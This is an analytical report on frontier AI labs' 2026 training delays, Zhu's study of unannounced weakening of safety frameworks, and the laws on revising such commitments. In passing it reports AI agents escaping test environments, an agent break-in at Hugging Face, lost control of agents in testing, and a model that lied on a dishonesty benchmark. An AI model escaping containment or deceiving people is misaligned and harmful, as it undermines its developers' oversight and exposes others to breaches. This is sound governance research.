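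The estimate is also an imperfect measure of what Anthropic gave up. It concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not the customers, staff and investors a lab could lose to competitors. A lab could lose six weeks of sales from a new model even if its research barely slowed.

Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report quoted in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). This is weak evidence, since the essay contained other news and share prices move for many reasons. Still, the price should have fallen if investors had thought that Anthropic would lose its place in the race over six weeks.

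In the same essay, Amodei promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. This wait slows progress more than a single training delay because it recurs with each such model. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in place throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

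Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants the law to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days at first. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition still limits the wait Anthropic will accept. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

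### Did the labs have to stop anyway?

OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence of voluntary restraint because they followed embarrassing failures. Its agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks before the first pause. Continuing unchanged might have brought more attacks, lawsuits and demands for regulation, and OpenAI may have stopped because it feared these more than falling behind its rivals.

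However, the pauses are better evidence about whether a lab can survive a pause, because OpenAI's reasons for stopping matter little to that question. OpenAI lost training time, abandoned a run and shelved a model, yet had a new model on the market by November. A lab that claims a few weeks' pause would ruin it now has to explain why it would suffer more than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's closest rival was also slowing. Anthropic disclosed escapes by its own models in the summer and responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing nonessential training, according to 北京商报. By the time Anthropic announced its November delay, OpenAI had lost time as well. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount. Because both companies slowed, each may have lost less ground to the other than if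 it had delayed alone.

Anthropic's delay is the better example of a free choice because Amodei said no incident had caused it. It still had political advantages, since a company asking Congress to slow the whole industry is more persuasive if it has slowed down itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

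Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had merely relabeled a natural gap between training runs. If the company had finished one generation of models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway, it gave up little. Someone with access to its schedules could check whether it had planned to start in November, and Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators who have such access.

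### Can only the leaders afford to wait?

All the delays in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest labs. A lab with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and still be ahead, but one already three months behind would fall further back and might lose its investors. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a smaller lab could survive.

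The leaders' models are also the most likely to cross a dangerous threshold first, so their ability to wait matters most. And restraint can bring benefits that offset what a lab gives up. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice after candidates told them so. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) is less flattering in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act as it does.

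### Choosing to wait and promising to wait

The November delay does not prove that Anthropic could have kept its old pause commitment, which Karnofsky feared might stop development for years. A lab that chooses to delay can do so when it has little to lose by waiting, and can resume whenever it likes. It wouldn't have that freedom if it had promised to pause, and might have to stop just after a rival released a better model.

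It does suggest that Anthropic could have kept a more limited promise. For example, it could have committed to wait at least six weeks whenever its safeguards were not ready, and required its board to explain publicly any decision to proceed after that. Its conduct in November suggests that it could have followed such a rule despite competition.

Anthropic still seems to want the stronger rule to apply to every lab. In his essay, Amodei calls for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This closely resembles the commitment Anthropic dropped, but would also bind rivals. His position fits the argument that a long pause is a collective action problem, and makes it less likely that Anthropic simply stopped believing in pauses.

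### What would be stronger evidence?

The delays of 2026 disprove the claim that competition always prevents a leading lab from slowing down, but it may still prevent a lab from stopping for long while its rivals carry on. A delay of three or four months would test this much better than one of six weeks. By Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab could lose its lead in three or four months but usually wouldn't in six weeks. A delay of more than six to twelve months would also test the fear of losing to China, since he thinks American labs are rarely further ahead of China than that.

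The scope of a delay matters as much as its length. If a lab stopped all research aimed at improving capabilities for six weeks, it would probably give up more than Anthropic did by postponing one run. The evidence would be stronger still if a written rule required the pause, and the lab had time to rewrite the rule but kept it while customers left for a better model.

Anthropic may soon face part of that test. According to CyberScoop, Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. If OpenAI or Google has pulled ahead by then and Anthropic still waits, any leading lab will find it harder to argue that its rivals left it no choice.

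## How much weakening do labs leave unannounced?

A lab that finds a promise too burdensome can rewrite it before it applies, and the public may not notice unless the lab points out the change. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks with what the labs told readers about each revision. Labs failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes to their commitments, and they did not mention 30% at all. The 64% figure is fairly stable when different coders apply the rules, but the 30% figure depends heavily on how they interpret vague announcements.

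### How the study counted changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Zhu also collected each lab's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and companion documents that show whether a missing commitment has moved elsewhere. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, 19 times in total. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

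Zhu counted a statement as a commitment whether it said the lab "must" do something or only that it "may". For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the lab had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or newly added it. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the lab, what the lab discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, while renumbering a section is not. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

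The next step was to ask what someone would learn from the lab's account alone. Zhu sorted the material changes into three groups:

- **announced**, if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction;
- **partly announced**, if the account names the commitment, or the general class it belongs to, but not what happened to it;
- **silent**, if the account does not mention even the class.

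The silent revision rate has two forms, which differ in how they treat vague announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### A worked example: version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It announced 28 of the 86 changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The share left unannounced is 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they don't (the lenient rate).

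Anthropic announced the end of its general pause commitment, among other changes, and explained it at length. It only partly announced a change to when it must test a model thoroughly. The old policy required such testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power and improved methods behind a model, or after six months of improvements to how staff get the most out of the model. Anthropic announced how often it would publish its new Risk Reports, but not that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

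One of the changes missing from Anthropic's announcement removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Anthropic had used this list for dangers it did not yet understand well enough to set a threshold.

### Labs are vaguer about weakening

Labs published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Labs did not announce 118 of them, and they only partly announced another 134, about a third of the total, by indicating roughly where the change was without saying what it was.

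On the strict reading, labs left 70% of weakenings unidentified (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears: labs left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unmentioned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So labs mention the areas where they loosened their promises about as often as those where they tightened them, but they are less clear about the direction of the change when they loosen a promise.

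An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research "substantially", for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. DeepMind dropped the number and the dates in the next version, but announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Microsoft cut the minimum frequency of its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve, and described this in its changelog as "adjusting" the schedule to match regulatory obligations.

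Zhu's overall finding that three-quarters of changes weakened or removed a commitment covers 306 changes to existing commitments and leaves out 173 new ones. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only about 48% of the total. The study therefore shows that labs usually loosen old promises when they edit them, but not that the frameworks have become weaker overall. That would depend on whether the new promises are as demanding as the existing ones, which a count cannot measure.

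### How the labs compare

The last column of the table leaves out new commitments.

| Lab and revision | Account published | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of edits that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | Itemized | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
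| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | Itemized | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | Not defined | Not defined | 65% |

The table does not support a precise ranking, because some revisions contain few changes. Microsoft's strict rate, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

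xAI has no rate because it published no account that could be complete or incomplete. For someone trying to follow its promises, that is worse than a poor account. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise from 64% to 71%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%. The company also missed its own schedule. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) said it planned to release an updated framework within three months, but the next version came out six months later. In that version, xAI (2025) planned to "continuously review and adjust" the framework, without giving a timetable.

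Anthropic is the only lab that publishes redlines, which it has done for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose summaries did not clearly identify two of them. But readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. This one contained 15, six of which were only editorial.

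Anthropic did not redline version 3.0, its largest revision, though it had published a redline for the much smaller change before it. The reason may be innocent, since a marked-up copy of an almost complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could still have listed the commitments it dropped. Its account of more than 14,000 words identified a third of the changes, whereas DeepMind's 358-word list for version 3.1 identified about half. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to fall as labs listed more separate items, while the length of the account mattered less. Eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern firmly.

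The study also suggests that Anthropic began loosening its pause commitment earlier than its announcements indicated. In version 2 (October 2024), the company replaced part of its original promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. The change was limited because any temporary substitute had to provide the same level of assurance, and Anthropic still promised to pause training in some cases.

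Labs sometimes edit a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine cases. Most only corrected errors or made other immaterial changes, but Meta deleted the words "match or" from a statement about which models its framework covers. As a result, the framework no longer seems to cover models that only match the most advanced systems.

### How reliable are the figures?

The most serious weakness is that only Zhu and a set of language models coded the changes. A version of Claude made the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and checked a sample of the rest. Zhu had also written the coding rules and expected to find silent changes, so these checks were not independent. Anthropic makes Claude, so the models were coding changes by their own developer as well as its rivals, which is a reason for extra caution when comparing labs.

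To test the coding, Zhu had the model repeat it three times, then re-examined all 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. Claims about how much weakening labs omit entirely therefore deserve much less confidence than claims about how much they fail to make clear.

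Two other Claude models later coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. Agreement on whether the lab had announced the change was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. However, both models' strict rates for the sample were within six percentage points of Zhu's.

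The results also depend on what counts as one change. A lab that loosens five related commitments and describes the changes in one vague sentence adds five to the strict count. When Zhu counted whole sections instead and gave a lab credit if it announced any change in a section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Every change also counts equally, whether it ends a promise to pause or makes a review less frequent. Labs announced several of the most important weakenings, including Anthropic's in version 3.0 and OpenAI's exception for what rivals do. The unannounced share might therefore be lower if changes were weighted by importance, though nobody has calculated it that way.

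Zhu's study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI labs are worse than other companies at explaining revisions. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) notes that internet platforms often change their terms with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice. This suggests the problem extends beyond AI, but the finding is about how platforms notify users, not what share of changes their notices identify.

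### What other reviews found

Stelling and colleagues looked at fewer revisions but described the wording in more detail. Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, updated their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August, it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to say that it "may" notify law enforcement. DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

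Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practices. They also cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as proof that a lab can explain a revision openly. That revision can still have a 67% strict rate, because a lab can explain thoroughly why it changed its approach without listing which promises it changed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgment. The institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could choose how to weight the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential.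 Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and xAI failed.

The Future of Life Institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' actions. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that also failed, told Axios that the institute's index penalizes developers who let customers download models and add their own safeguards.

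The panel's views probably affect the grades more than they affect the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the published frameworks. But "weakened or voided" covers changes of very different severity. Meta, for example, changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and said so in its changelog. It still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level before it releases such a model, so it gave up less than the new label suggests.

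These three studies agree that leading labs have loosened their commitments, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work. Zhu used examples from Stelling and colleagues to set the standard for coding.

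### Changes that a text comparison misses

A lab can also stop following a promise without editing it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether outsiders could tell if companies were keeping their promises. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

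A company can score low without having broken its word, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything and it has good reasons to keep security measures confidential. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed at one point in time, not whether they had revised their commitments. Their results mean that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is keeping a promise, even when the promise stays the same for years. They also had a problem similar to Zhu's, since their two human scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

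Continuous monitoring can connect a lab's policy edits to its conduct. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. One case it analyzed was xAI's limit on dishonesty. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable, and Zhu found no explanation from the company. Someone who read only the new version would not know about the earlier limit or the dispute over it.

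The Watchtower's log of edits cannot show what share of all changes went unannounced. The Midas Project, which runs it, also campaigns against what it calls "corporate propaganda", so it has an interest in finding bad behavior. But anyone with the old and new texts can check whether an edit took place.

Individual experts sometimes catch silent changes too. In 2025 OpenAI added a footnote under which fine-tuned versions (copies given extra training for a particular purpose) of a model below its High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI did not mention this in its changelog. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025).

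### What silence shows about motive

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. The first is structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Challenger. In a specialized organization, each group sees only its own part, so nobody sees how small departures add up. At a lab, the people who write the changelog may list the changes they intended and overlook others that followed from them. That would make labs' accounts incomplete, but it doesn't explain why they would omit bad news more often than good news.

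The second explanation is decoupling, in which an organization presents itself one way to outsiders and acts another way. Such a lab would advertise its new safeguards and say less about the ones it loosened. The 18-point gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits this explanation better. Zhu still does not infer that labs meant to conceal anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

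The gap is also weaker evidence of decoupling than it first appears, because it comes from vague announcements rather than complete omissions. A lab might be vague to avoid criticism or because a change is hard to summarize. The coding rules may also contribute to the gap. If a lab made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, but announced only the stricter part, the change would count as a weakening that the lab had not clearly announced.

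None of this helps much to separate forced reversals from chosen ones, because Zhu did not record whether anyone had pressured the labs. Labs also fail to clearly identify most of their changes, including many improvements, so a single unannounced edit is weak evidence of the lab's motive.

An omission is more informative when the rest of the account is detailed. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's 2025 changelog mentioned that a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" had become discretionary. But OpenAI did disclose its exception based on what rivals do. A company trying to hide its most embarrassing change would probably have left that out first, unless it expected critics to find it anyway.

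## What does the law require when a lab weakens a promise?

A lab can legally weaken almost any safety commitment. If the commitment is in its safety framework, the lab may have to publish the new text and give a reason. California has required this of the largest developers since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice accept a similar duty. None of these rules requires a lab to list every promise it loosened. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors can bring larger penalties, but they mainly punish false statements rather than changes to a commitment.

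### Rules written for AI labs

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models in New York | Companies that sign it |
| Duty when a framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Write a changelog saying how and why; send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
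| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None of its own; fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Known penalties | None | Not yet in force | None |

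SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A lab that skips a promised test now risks a fine, where before it risked only criticism. But the act sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise. A lab can therefore rewrite a burdensome promise instead of breaking it, and the state can't fine it for the change as long as it explains the change within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it.

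The act covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So OpenAI could still delete a ban on military use without justifying the change. When a lab releases a new frontier model, it must publish any general restrictions on how people may use the model, but it need not explain why they differ from the previous ones.

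SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep that information for five years.

The act gives special protection to employees whose job is to deal with the most serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to journalists. A lab's decision to weaken a promise is usually lawful, so an employee who knows only that the stated reason was a pretext may have no protected way to say so.

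If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report contributed to the lab's action against them, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Outsiders similarly ask whether a lab would have relaxed a commitment without the pressure it cites. But in a retaliation case, the lab, which has the records, must answer the question.

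New York's law copies most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires frameworks to describe a lab's practices "in detail" and gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature then cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

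The EU's penalties could be much larger. A fine of 3% would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act also binds companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025. According to Zhu, the code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every twelve months. A regulator therefore receives a signatory's old and new texts, though the public may not see everything the regulator sees.

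The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from The Midas Project in February 2026. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the act, so The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court itself.

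### A reason is not a list

A lab could loosen 15 promises and announce that it has "simplified the framework to focus on the most serious risks". That statement may satisfy SB 53 because it is arguably a justification, but readers couldn't use it to find the 15 promises. The EU requires labs to explain in a changelog how the framework changed as well as why, but Zhu argues that a general description could satisfy that duty too.

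The justification might also be a pretext. If a lab blamed competition for a change it had planned for other reasons, the attorney general could argue that the lab had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The lab would probably answer that the competition was real and that the statement was made in good faith. The act does not specify whether a lab's justification must give its actual motive, and no court is known to have decided this.

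Zhu proposes an enumeration duty that would require a lab to list each material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. A redline would satisfy the duty and is easy to produce with ordinary software, but readers would have to find the important edits themselves. A list is easier to read, but the lab has to decide which changes are material, a term SB 53 does not define. Requiring both would address each weakness.

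Readers also need the old text to verify a lab's account of what it changed. Anthropic keeps a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for its legal duties, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. A duty to list changes would therefore work better if labs also had to keep every past version online.

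New York may be able to adopt such a duty without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider further publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and a list of changes seems to qualify. A New York rule could also benefit readers elsewhere, since the labs publish their frameworks online.

The existing duty to give a reason has not visibly made labs more open. Zhu compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect, counting vague announcements as failures to identify a change. Labs failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three earlier revisions (92 of 153) and 67% in the five later ones (160 of 239). This is too little evidence to show that the law made disclosure worse. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's failure rate rose while DeepMind's fell. SB 53 also does not require labs to list their changes,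 so there was little reason to expect them to start doing so.

xAI's revision of June 2026 is a better test of what the act does require. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no account of them from the company. If xAI is a large developer under the act and the revision was material as a whole, it owed the public a justification within 30 days. xAI may have published one that Zhu did not find. But if it did not, California has an unusually simple case to bring, because the state would not have to prove anything about the company's motives.

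### What deception law adds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

The FTC has applied the ban on unfair or deceptive practices to a company that changed a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had told customers that it would not share their personal information. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to people who had signed up under the old ones. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the change retroactively was unfair, and Gateway settled. By that reasoning, a lab takes a greater legal risk if it changes how it treats data it has already collected than if it changes its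 rules for future models.

Consumer law doesn't suit safety commitments well because they mostly protect people who aren't customers. The FTC would struggle to show that many subscribers chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to pause training. It would have an easier case if a lab sold a model to hospitals by describing security tests that it had stopped running. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can get an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. The FTC is not known to have brought a case against a lab for relaxing a safety commitment.

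### When investors can sue

When a lab sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in 2026, investors can sue it over false statements. Under the main federal antifraud rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, that they relied on the false statement, and that it caused them a loss. If the statement was in the documents for a share offering, investors generally do not have to prove intent.

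Silence alone rarely makes a lab liable. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under this antifraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes the company's other statements misleading. A lab that silently dropped a testing commitment would face less legal risk than one that dropped it and kept telling investors that it tested every model.

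Vague promises expose a lab to even less legal risk. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued the company after its chief executive resigned, having broken the ethics code it promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the suit, holding that such a code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone will follow it. A lab could make the same argument about a promise to "prioritize safety".

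Investors must also have lost money before they can recover damages. Relaxing a commitment usually helps a lab's business, so shareholders may have no loss to sue over until an accident or scandal lowers the share price. Securities law therefore does more to deter a lab from secretly breaking its promises than from openly weakening them.

### Promises made to an attorney general

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, it needed to satisfy the state attorneys general who supervise charities before it restructured in 2025. After an investigation of about a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta secured concessions that OpenAI would prioritize safety, use charitable assets for their intended purpose, and stay in California, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

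OpenAI cannot withdraw from such an agreement by editing its website, but others must rely on the attorney general to enforce it. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Attorney General Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. The coalition had no power to demand documents, so it could only ask him to demand them.

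Elon Musk, an early donor, had sued OpenAI directly, claiming that it took his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. A jury decided that month that he had waited too long to sue, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had deceived him. Anyone who relies on a lab's promise also risks suing too late, because a lab can weaken a promise over several years and it may be unclear when the time limit began to run.

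### What the 2026 state lawsuits allege

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

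Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the attack itself. Under that act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, a serious breach but far below the act's threshold for catastrophe.

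The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities, so 200 violations by each would add up to $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. He is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Orders to change its practices could matter more than the penalties, because they could limit how OpenAI tests its models.

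OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' problems may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

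Florida filed the first state suit in June, against OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could deter an executive more than a fine paid by the company.

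Some of the statements in Florida's case are easier to test than others. PPC Land quotes OpenAI describing safety as "core to our mission", and also quotes an advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". A court can check whether the protections were always on, but it would be much harder to prove that safety was not core to OpenAI's mission.

Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the request as under deliberation. In California, the court must still decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading and whether risky testing can be a public nuisance. Even if both states win, the rulings may do little to clarify the law on relaxed commitments, because the states accuse OpenAI of giving false assurances, and a lab that openly withdraws a promise no longer claims to follow it.

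### Do legal duties make labs promise less?

These laws give labs a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a lab that runs nine of the ten tests it committed to can be in violation, while a lab that commits to only five and runs them all is not. A lawyer might advise replacing "we will test every model" with "we test models where appropriate", because it is hard to prove that a lab broke the second promise.

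The clearest sign of this is that labs have begun to write separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address requirements in California and the EU, and left "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had already separated its documents similarly. A lab may do this to keep its more ambitious promises out of a regulator's reach, or just because it is easier to show compliance in a document organized around the law.

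The separation might not work. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements also has no exception for documents a lab calls voluntary.

Other evidence is weak or supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic moved its security audit commitments from the RSP into its compliance document, which probably made them easier to enforce. In Zhu's sample, 78% of edits weakened a commitment before SB 53 took effect and 72% did afterward, so the law did not obviously increase the share of weakening edits. Labs were also becoming vaguer before the law applied. For example, Google DeepMind removed the number from one of its thresholds in 2025.

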